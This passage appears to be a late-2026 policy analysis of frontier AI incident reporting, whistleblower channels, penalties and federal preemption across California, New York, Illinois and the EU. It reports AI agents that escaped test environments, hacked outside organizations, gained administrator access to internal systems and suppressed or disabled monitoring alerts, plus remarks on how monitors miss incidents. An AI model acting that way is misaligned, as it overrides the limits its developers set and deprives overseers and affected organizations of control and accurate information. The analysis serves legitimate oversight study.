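Outsiders can find some breaches by comparing public documents. In its framework, OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had not published these tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The company said it was confident that it complied. Only someone with inside knowledge could say whether OpenAI had made the assessments and kept them private.

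### The anonymous channel inside the company

Every large frontier developer must run a "reasonable internal process" that lets covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously. Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the company to update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a covered employee has accused of wrongdoing.

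Under the quarterly rule, a middle manager who wants to suppress a complaint must also keep it from the board. But the statute doesn't define "reasonable" or prohibit the company from trying to identify the person who complained. If only 12 people worked on a test, a detailed complaint about it could reveal its author. LawAI also warns that a company might assign the channel to its legal department, whose duty is to the company and not to the employee.

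An employee can use the channel on a good-faith belief, but the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and punished them.

### Protection against retaliation

A frontier developer of any size can't retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report, or use a contract to prevent such a report. A confidentiality agreement therefore can't stop a covered employee from making a protected report to the Attorney General. The developer must also notify covered employees of their rights, by posting a permanent notice in the workplace or by writing to them every year.

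Suppose a covered employee makes a protected report on 2 March and the company dismisses her on 23 March, citing poor performance. In court, she must show that the report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. That would be difficult if her January review was excellent and nobody had criticized her work before the report.

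She can also ask for a temporary order against the company while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other employees from reporting, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

The government's fine is much less of a deterrent than a lawsuit, where damages could be far higher. LawAI puts the fine at up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 percent of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer.

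LawAI criticizes SB 53 for not protecting whistleblowers' relatives, since couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI. California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap. According to the workplace notice in LaborLawCenter's *CA Whistleblowers Protection*, employers may not retaliate against an employee because a family member made a report protected by the general law. But if a covered employee reported a danger that didn't involve a violation of the law, this rule wouldn't clearly protect her husband.

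SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect employees who go to the press or otherwise warn the public, even about an imminent danger.

### What the state does with an employee's report

Covered employees can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, so LawAI's criticism that the state's external channels have no confidentiality requirement is not quite right for the hotline. The hotline is also open to "persons" with information about possible violations, so a contractor or a group like the Midas Project could call it, but they would not gain SB 53's employment protections by doing so.

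The employee has less assurance of confidentiality after the initial review. SB 53 exempts a covered employee's report from public-records requests, but the Attorney General or Cal OES may share it with the same recipients as an incident report. Officials must consider certain risks before sharing it, but not the risk of exposing the employee.

In January 2026, LawAI also doubted that the Attorney General had a clear mandate to act on a report of danger when no law had been broken. General laws may offer a way to act, since the state brought the November lawsuit under those on unfair business practices and public nuisance. If the courts accept that approach, an employee's warning could be useful even when the company has met every SB 53 deadline.

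From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about covered employees' reports. It must omit anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, as well as the kinds of sensitive information that Cal OES must leave out of its own summary. SB 53 doesn't expressly require anyone to publish the annual report. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first due date but shows no report filed yet.

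The report will cover only disclosures that the Attorney General has reviewed, and SB 53 sets no deadline for that review. The report also doesn't have to include disclosures from employees who aren't "covered". Employees may therefore have made disclosures even if the first report lists none.

### Reports from the public

Developers and members of the public can confidentially report a critical safety incident through the Cal OES portal. Both use the same form, which includes a question that is hard for an outsider to answer: why the incident qualifies. Hugging Face, for example, could have described the attack on its servers in July, but it didn't yet know that the agents were OpenAI's or whether they had deceived OpenAI.

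Under SB 53, Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers but "may review" those from the public. This discretion is understandable, because thousands of people might use the form to complain about ordinary chatbot mistakes. But it also lets officials ignore reports that might contradict the developers' accounts, and any report they don't read would be missing from the annual summary.

Cal OES could reduce this problem without new legislation. It could commit to briefly checking every public report and fully reviewing any that named a developer and included evidence, such as server logs. It could also compare the public's reports with developers' filings. If a hospital reported an AI-run attack that had injured patients, and no developer had filed a matching report after 15 days, officials would have good reason to ask questions.

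### The EU's three forms

The AI Office launched its whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. Users don't need a safety job, which California's special protection requires. They can report any suspected violation of the AI Act by a general-purpose model provider, without showing that the violation could kill 50 people.

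Whistleblowers can write to the AI Office anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning who they are, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An investigator could ask a whistleblower which test a company had left out of its model report, then request the results from the company.

When the Commission launched its whistleblower tool, it warned that people who broke confidentiality agreements to report violations did not yet have legal protection against retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. The Commission said the EU's Whistleblower Directive would cover reports under the Act from 2 August 2026. An employee who reported OpenAI's May testing problems immediately would have done so more than two months before that date.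 The directive also protects some people who go public, for example about an imminent danger, which SB 53 doesn't expressly do.

An employee in San Francisco could apparently use the tool, but the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, which would be hard to apply to a dismissal in California. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority" but not to a foreign one. Anonymity may therefore protect many employees of the leading developers better than the law does.

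Members of the public have fewer options. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts complaints about certain AI systems but not about violations of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models. Complainants must also identify themselves. Businesses that build AI systems on another company's model can complain about violations of those articles through a separate form, described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, but they too must identify themselves. A water company attacked by an AI agent couldn't use that form unless it had built an AI system on the provider's model.

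### New York's older protections

The RAISE Act doesn't appear to have a whistleblower chapter like California's. Workers must rely on section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which is broader in some ways. It covers contractors as well as employees, and LawAI notes that it protects reports of significant harm to even one person. A contractor could therefore report a dangerous model without having to judge whether it might kill 50 people. However, workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body.

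Once the RAISE Act takes effect, workers will also be able to report a missed 72-hour deadline as a violation. In September, Attorney General Letitia James directed employees and "others with information" about possible violations to her whistleblower portal. They can use it anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The RAISE Act's special public-records exemption doesn't appear to cover these complaints, so keeping them confidential would depend on general exemptions, such as those for personal privacy and law enforcement.

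### Known use in 2026

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published figures on how many people have used these channels, or confirmed that a whistleblower's report started an investigation. This is weak evidence that nobody has used them, since the reports are confidential and publicly crediting an employee's report might expose the employee.

Some employees have voiced concerns without any public record that they filed a formal report. The California Attorney General's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". An investigator would learn more from an employee who could name a particular test and the date the company found out what had gone wrong than from a general warning like this one.

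## Investigations and penalties behind the reports

In California and New York, the state's Attorney General has to go to court to get the main penalties for a missing, late or false report. The European Commission can demand evidence and impose fines itself, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice.

### California's penalties apply only to large developers

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A large frontier developer risks the penalty if it fails to send or publish a required document, fails to report an incident as the law requires, makes a prohibited false statement or doesn't follow its own framework. A late incident report is also a violation, because the 15-day deadline is part of the duty to report.

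Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. If Cal OES noticed that a report was two months late, it could tell the Attorney General but couldn't impose a fine itself.

SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty provision doesn't mention them, so they face no penalty under SB 53 for breaking either rule. Suppose a developer loses control of a frontier model, the model injures a hospital patient, and the developer hides the incident. Under SB 53, the developer could owe up to $1 million if it had $600 million in revenue, but would face no fine if it had $400 million.

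The Attorney General could still try California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" business practice. A court can order the company to comply and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Hiding one incident might therefore lead to a total penalty of only $2,500, which is very little for a company that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

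### What makes a report false

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also can't make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk may not cover every lie in an incident report. If a company discovered an incident on 3 March but wrote 20 March on the form to hide that it reported late, the false date isn't obviously a statement about catastrophic risk. If the Attorney General found evidence of the real date, they could seek a penalty for the late report instead.

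Vague statements are also much safer for a company than precise ones. An investigator can check a claim that a model passed all 40 of its tests, but would find it far harder to prove that "we consider the risk low" was false, especially since SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

### Who in California can check

Cal OES can't demand the test results or logs behind a report. The Attorney General can, because California's Government Code lets the office subpoena records during an investigation and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. But the office needs some reason to investigate, and a plausible report that leaves out the bad news doesn't provide one.

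Cal OES may not be allowed to share the quarterly summaries. The Attorney General can sue over a false summary but may have no clear right to get a copy from the agency, so prosecutors might have to subpoena the company for one.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticized SB 53 in November 2025 for lacking verification. The criticism is largely right, even though Senator Scott Wiener presented the law as "trust, but verify". The original plan included independent audits from 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. A subpoena is a form of verification, but it usually comes after something has gone wrong, while an audit can find a problem that nobody has complained about.

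### New York's higher penalty for repeat violations

From 1 January 2027, New York's Attorney General will be able to sue large frontier developers that fail to file required reports or make false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version of the RAISE Act that the Legislature passed in June 2025 set maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

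The ceiling for each later violation is therefore three times as high in New York as in California. If a company hid an incident and then filed a misleading summary about the same model, total penalties could reach $2 million in California. In New York they could reach $4 million if the court treated the summary as a later violation rather than as part of the first. As in California, the main penalties don't apply to smaller developers, although these developers must report incidents.

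The DFS office has some influence through registration, since a large developer can't lawfully operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and paid fees. But the act doesn't make registration depend on the quality of a company's safety reports. The department is used to examining the books of banks and insurers under banking and insurance laws, but the RAISE Act doesn't expressly give the new office a similar right to inspect AI developers.

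The office could use its rulemaking power to require more evidence after an incident. Otherwise, checking a report would mostly fall to the Attorney General. Under the state's Executive Law, the Attorney General can subpoena evidence of repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business, but one late report might not meet that standard.

### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had much stronger powers over providers of general-purpose models, which it can use without waiting for an incident. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require a provider to hand over technical documentation, test results and any other information needed to check compliance. If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source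 code.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Taking a model off the market could cost the provider more than a fine. If the model earned €4 billion a year from EU customers, a three-month withdrawal would cost about €1 billion in revenue. However, the Commission can use Article 93 only where necessary and appropriate, and it would find it hard to justify withdrawing a safe model because of a late report.

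The Commission can fine a provider for breaking its duties under the Act, refusing access to a model, ignoring a measure under Article 93, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. It must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

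That last ground makes it easier to punish a false report. Suppose a company tells the AI Office that an attack lasted three hours when its logs show two days. The Commission can formally request the logs. If the company leaves out the second day, the Commission can fine it for the incomplete answer alone, even if lawyers still disagree about whether the attack was a serious incident.

Under the EU AI Act, the fixed €15 million ceiling applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, because 3 percent of its turnover would be less than that. A provider with €100 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to 15 percent of it, but would face no penalty under SB 53.

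### One unreported incident at a very large company

The table shows the maximum penalties for a developer with €40 billion in annual turnover that fails to report one incident covered by all three laws. For simplicity, one dollar equals one euro here.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who seeks or imposes the penalty | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court | The Commission |
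| Ceiling | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | €1.2 billion |
| Share of annual turnover | 0.0025% | 0.0025%, or 0.0075% | 3% |
| Time the company needs to take in that much revenue | 13 minutes | 13 minutes, or 39 minutes | 11 days |

The EU's maximum fine is 1,200 times California's, but an actual fine could be much closer to the American figures. The fine must be proportionate, and the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. A company that reported a minor incident a week late and then cooperated could expect to pay a tiny fraction of €1.2 billion. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

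European data protection law gives some idea of the gap between maximum and actual fines. It allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover for the worst breaches. In 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, then a record, for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The breach affected a huge number of people over several years, but the fine was only about 1 percent of Meta's turnover.

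As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined a developer for a missing or false report under any of the three AI laws, so nobody can predict the first fine from past ones. Courts in California and New York could also set a penalty far below the maximum.

The deterrent effect of a penalty also depends on the chance of getting caught. If a company thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone will discover a hidden incident, the maximum California penalty has an expected cost of only $100,000, which might be less than its lawyers would charge to prepare the report. Bad publicity and lawsuits from victims are probably stronger reasons to be honest, at least for a company of this size.

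### How states investigated OpenAI

After the Hugging Face intrusion, state officials mainly used laws that long predate frontier AI. Alabama, which has no equivalent of SB 53, had subpoenaed OpenAI by 21 August. The state asked for all potentially relevant documents to find out whether the company had broken consumer-protection laws, including the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of states also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed it could run them safely.

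California opened its investigation in September and announced an investigative subpoena in early October. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had by then notified 100 outside organizations about what it called "misaligned activity" by its models. Some notices concerned models that had bypassed an organization's security controls or might have disrupted an online service.

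On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He mainly alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. He also alleges that swarms of experimental agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

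California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay civil penalties (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). It also wants the company to give up any profits from practices the state considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### Why the suit relies on older laws

The front page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code provision on public nuisances, but not SB 53. Press accounts of the suit don't mention an SB 53 claim either. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta comparing AI with cars and toys, which companies also can't build or test without proper safeguards if they can hurt people.

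Pho reported that officials had already concluded that the intrusion didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, so Bonta would have had to contradict Cal OES to argue that OpenAI should have reported it. He might have had more success arguing that OpenAI broke its SB 53 framework or made misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but he would have had to connect those statements to the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk.

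The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading business statements without any such threshold. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $2,500, but the total can far exceed SB 53's penalties because a court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. It is unclear whether OpenAI's safety statements reached consumers in a comparable way.

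The nuisance claim is more unusual. A public nuisance harms or obstructs a whole community, as a polluted stream does, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. California courts have applied this to companies that promoted lead paint. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. That argument makes sense for organizations that had to repair their systems after an attack. It is less certain that a court will treat the risk of future attacks as a nuisance, or order a company to change how it tests software.

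The state could still ask to add an SB 53 claim if the lawsuit uncovers a missed report. Boone reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That seems closer to SB 53's definition of deception than the Hugging Face intrusion does, because agents used for ordinary internal work aren't in a test designed to make them deceive anyone. But being able to disable monitoring doesn't show that the agents did so deceptively, and the increase in catastrophic risk would have to be material. No public record shows whether OpenAI reported the matter to Cal OES.

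### "The full universe of incidents"

Bonta's complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, in particular by refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state objected that the messages contained only "high-level descriptions of select security incidents" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

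Those messages may include some of the notices that OpenAI sent to 100 organizations. If so, the state had seen fewer notices than the victims received in total, and its copies had passages blacked out. The figures of 80 and 100 aren't directly comparable, because one loss of control can affect several organizations or none.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that don't follow its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

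The first part of the reply is somewhat persuasive, since Anthropic and Google have disclosed incidents too. But neither that nor the amount OpenAI has published answers the complaint about missing details. A thorough public account of incident 1 doesn't much help an investigator who wants to know about incident 57. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to resist, for example because the state's request was too broad or would have exposed security weaknesses, but the reported statements don't include any. All of this remains an allegation until a court rules on it.

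Subpoenas are also slow when a company resists. Prosecutors can ask a judge to enforce one, but the company can contest the request, and each round may take weeks. By the time of the lawsuit, nearly four months after OpenAI revealed its role in the intrusion, the state said it still lacked a full list.

### The Commission's planned investigations

The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. The AI Office had already sent them questions in October.

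The Commission could open an investigation without having found a breach. It would have to send the companies its preliminary findings and let them respond before it could fine them. The companies could also argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests, and the Commission might then lose even if nobody disputed the facts.

An answer like the one OpenAI allegedly gave California would be much riskier under the EU AI Act. If the Commission formally requested a list of every containment breach and the company sent only a few dozen redacted descriptions, the Commission could fine it up to 3 percent of turnover for the incomplete answer alone. California's Attorney General would first need a court order, and SB 53 has no separate penalty for answering a question from Cal OES in too little detail. However, a company might use the EU Act's research exemption to argue that the Commission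 has no right to ask about tests the Act doesn't cover.

Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has a growing investigation of OpenAI and other developers. Several authorities may therefore request the same logs.

### What a filed report can miss

Companies can report only what their monitoring catches. If OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, as it claims, an honest report filed the day before it found out wouldn't have mentioned the attack, and a penalty for false statements wouldn't have improved the report. According to Johnson, METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions telling those models how to behave.

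Even good monitoring wouldn't have produced many filings in California, because most of the 80 or more losses of control probably didn't injure anyone. OpenAI could have known about all of them and filed nothing without breaking SB 53's reporting rules. The state learned the number through an investigation it opened because a victim had gone public.

A heavier fine would help most when a company knows about a reportable incident and decides to hide it. It would do little about incidents that fall outside the definition, and it might make companies more guarded in what they write. SB 53 doesn't prevent the Attorney General from using a company's incident report as the starting point for a lawsuit.

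Outside evaluators can fill some of the gap, but only as far as the company allows. Duball cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during their review of the intrusion. OpenAI said the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators, although companies do need rules for handling secrets and the details of the case aren't public. SB 53 wouldn't clearly protect employees who share information with outside evaluators, because it doesn't list evaluators among the recipients of protected reports.

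A regulator with inspection powers could avoid some of this by choosing what to look at. For example, it might ask every large developer for its monitoring logs from the same randomly chosen week and compare them with the incidents each developer had reported. The Commission could try this under its existing powers, at least for models on the EU market. In California, Cal OES would need new legislation, and one option is the independent testing that the Governor's office recommended in November.

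## Federal substitutes and sharing between governments

A frontier developer that loses control of a model in 2027 may have to report the incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. SB 53 lets Cal OES reduce this paperwork by allowing developers to follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal government adopts a good enough one. California might then stop receiving incident reports.

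### California's federal-deference clause

The clause is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13, which Counsel Stack reproduces. It works like this:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
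2. A developer that wants to follow the federal text declares this to Cal OES.
3. The developer then counts as complying with California's incident rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. If it fails to meet them, it violates SB 53.
4. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation. The agency must revoke it if the federal text no longer qualifies.

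Suppose Cal OES designates a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, and a developer that has opted into that rule files its federal report on the fifth day. The developer has broken state law, even though California's own rule would have allowed 15 days, because it chose to follow the federal rule instead.

The inclusion of guidance documents is unusual because federal guidance is not normally binding. A developer that opted in to designated guidance, however, would violate SB 53 if it did not follow that guidance.

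SB 53 specifies that the federal text "does not need to require critical safety incident reporting to the State of California". If every developer opted in to a rule that sent reports only to federal officials, Cal OES would have nothing to review or forward to lawmakers. Its annual summary covers only incidents it has reviewed, so the summary could list none even in a year when federal officials received a dozen reports. California could still punish a developer for missing a federal deadline, but it would have no routine way to learn that the deadline had been missed.

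The clause doesn't cover the quarterly summaries, because a developer that opts in counts as complying only with "this section", meaning section 22757.13, and the duty to send summaries is in section 22757.12. California could therefore keep receiving companies' assessments of the risks from their internal models while no longer receiving reports of incidents involving those models.

### New York asks for a copy

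New York's clause is nearly the same, but it closes the biggest gap. According to the text reproduced by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, a developer that uses the federal route must send the DFS office a copy of each incident report at the same time it sends the report to federal authorities. The office would still have incidents to review and count in its annual report. The clause also replaces only the duty to report incidents, so developers would still have to submit internal-use summaries.

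California could add the same requirement with one sentence of legislation. Cal OES might also be able to designate only federal rules under which the state gets a copy, since the statute allows but doesn't require the agency to designate a qualifying rule.

### Illinois's law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it otherwise closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws.

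Illinois's private filings also resemble those under the other laws. Large frontier developers send regular summaries of internal-use risk to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. They report incidents to both that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The Attorney General, the state's main enforcer, therefore gets incident reports directly, without relying on another office to forward them.

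The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, sets out the audit rules. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's framework and transparency rules. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may forbid note-taking or insist that the auditor read them on its premises. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and sends the same copy to the state. No filing in California shows that an auditor has checked a company's claims. An Illinois official could learn this from the redacted report but still might not see the evidence.

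The amendment's federal-deference clause is broader than the other two, because a developer that opts in to a qualifying federal rule counts as complying with the whole act. To qualify, the federal rule must require independent audits as well as incident reports. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, confirms that the enacted law includes a federal compliance option.

| If the state accepts a federal rule | California | New York | Illinois (May 2026 text) |
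|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| Must the rule require outside audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the state get a copy of each incident report? | Not required | Yes, at the same time | Not required |
| Are internal-use summaries still due? | Yes | Yes | Apparently not, to the extent that the developer meets the federal rule |

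A separate Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would treat a developer as meeting its publication requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's safety rules. None of the three enacted state laws accepts a foreign rule as a substitute.

### Nothing to designate yet

As of early December 2026, neither California nor New York appears to have designated a federal rule, probably because no suitable one exists. Davis Polk wrote in its analysis of the final RAISE Act that there was no federal standard for reporting these incidents.

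The closest candidate for a federal substitute is probably the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which provides for reports to a federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours. But the act deals with attacks on companies' computer systems, so a model that deceived its own developer wouldn't obviously count, and Congress didn't design it to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

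Leading developers have voluntarily agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models, but these agreements don't qualify as a federal substitute because they aren't laws, regulations or guidance documents. If the center published guidance on how to report AI incidents, Cal OES could designate it, provided it was at least as strict as SB 53.

### Preemption, and what an executive order can't do

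Under these clauses, each state decides whether to accept a federal rule in place of its own, and can go back to its own if the federal one gets weaker. Preemption removes that choice because Congress can override state laws on a subject whether or not the states consider the federal replacement adequate.

The President can't override state AI laws alone. In December 2025, Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which Davis Polk describes as aimed at checking "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws. CIO Dive reports that the order called for a task force to challenge such laws in court. The task force would have to persuade a judge that a law such as SB 53 conflicts with existing federal law or unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Developers still have to file reports under the state laws unless a court agrees.

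Members of Congress have tried several versions of preemption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The following month they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

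### What the FRONTIER Act would collect

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would move confidential reporting to the Commerce Department. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would receive incident reports within 72 hours and summaries of internal-use risk every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule.

In some ways the federal channel would be better than California's. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model, or unauthorized access to its weights, as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion would very probably have been reportable if the models involved had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The Under Secretary would have to review the quarterly summaries, which Cal OES doesn't have to do, and could add questions to the incident form by regulation. Developers that redacted a published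 document would have to send the Under Secretary the full text.

The bill has weaker protections against public access. Like California's law, it limits the reports to officials with a need to know. But its special exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act covers material from outside verification organizations, not incident reports or quarterly summaries. To keep those confidential, developers would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for confidential commercial information.

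State attorneys general could opt in to receive both kinds of filing. This would help California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who now has no clear right to get the quarterly summaries from Cal OES. It would also help attorneys general in states with no frontier AI law, such as Alabama, which had to subpoena OpenAI. Attorneys general who opted in could also sue over violations of the reporting rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority.

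However, the opt-in operates "pursuant to" regulations that the Under Secretary may write but doesn't have to. Without those regulations, states might have no practical way to join. The bill also doesn't provide for sending reports to emergency agencies, governors or state legislatures.

### What the states would lose

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "enforcing" suggests that the sponsors meant to cover existing laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California could still argue that its duties aren't "new" because they date from 2025.

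If a court accepted the sponsors' reading, California would lose both of its private filings. The incident reports clearly fall within section 9. The quarterly summaries almost certainly do too, because section 9 covers disclosing to a state the results of testing or evaluating a model for catastrophic risk.

Some state powers would survive. Section 9 preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, so Bonta could probably continue his unfair competition and public nuisance suit against OpenAI. SB 53's employee protections may also survive, since they don't clearly fall within the three areas. But employees would have fewer violations to report if the state could no longer enforce the filing duties.

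A more immediate problem is that the Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set up the federal reporting system, but section 9 would override state law as soon as the bill was enacted. If the bill passed as written, developers could stop reporting incidents to the states that day and have no federal system to report them to for almost six months. Legislators could fix this by keeping the state duties in force until the federal system opened.

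The case for one national rule is fairly strong. An incident is the same whichever state receives the report, and a single agency could compare reports from every developer. The harder problem is keeping a national rule up to date. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that states such as California pass hundreds of bills a year and can correct a mistake, while updating a federal law may take years even when most people agree on the change. It therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and incidents are covered.

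The FRONTIER Act only partly meets that test. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that, so the threshold would have to be lowered to cover them. The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues offers California's experience as evidence for federal policymakers, who would have less of that evidence if Congress ended the state's reporting after a year or two.

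### The draft linked to Anthropic

In October 2026, Politico published another proposal, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the 37-page bill would make the Commerce Department the regulator of the most powerful models, require developers to report dangerous incidents within days, and have outside evaluators grade the models every 180 days. States could no longer impose their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting or evaluation, though they would keep their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection.

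The draft never names Anthropic, and Rijo couldn't confirm who wrote it. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the text after a backlash from safety advocates, which leaves little doubt that it was involved.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. This criticism mainly concerns the government's power to block a model. The draft is stronger on coverage, because its threshold of 10^25 operations would reach capable models that both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act miss. The draft and the FRONTIER Act would have much the same effect on state reporting, since each would replace the states' incident rules with a federal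 one.

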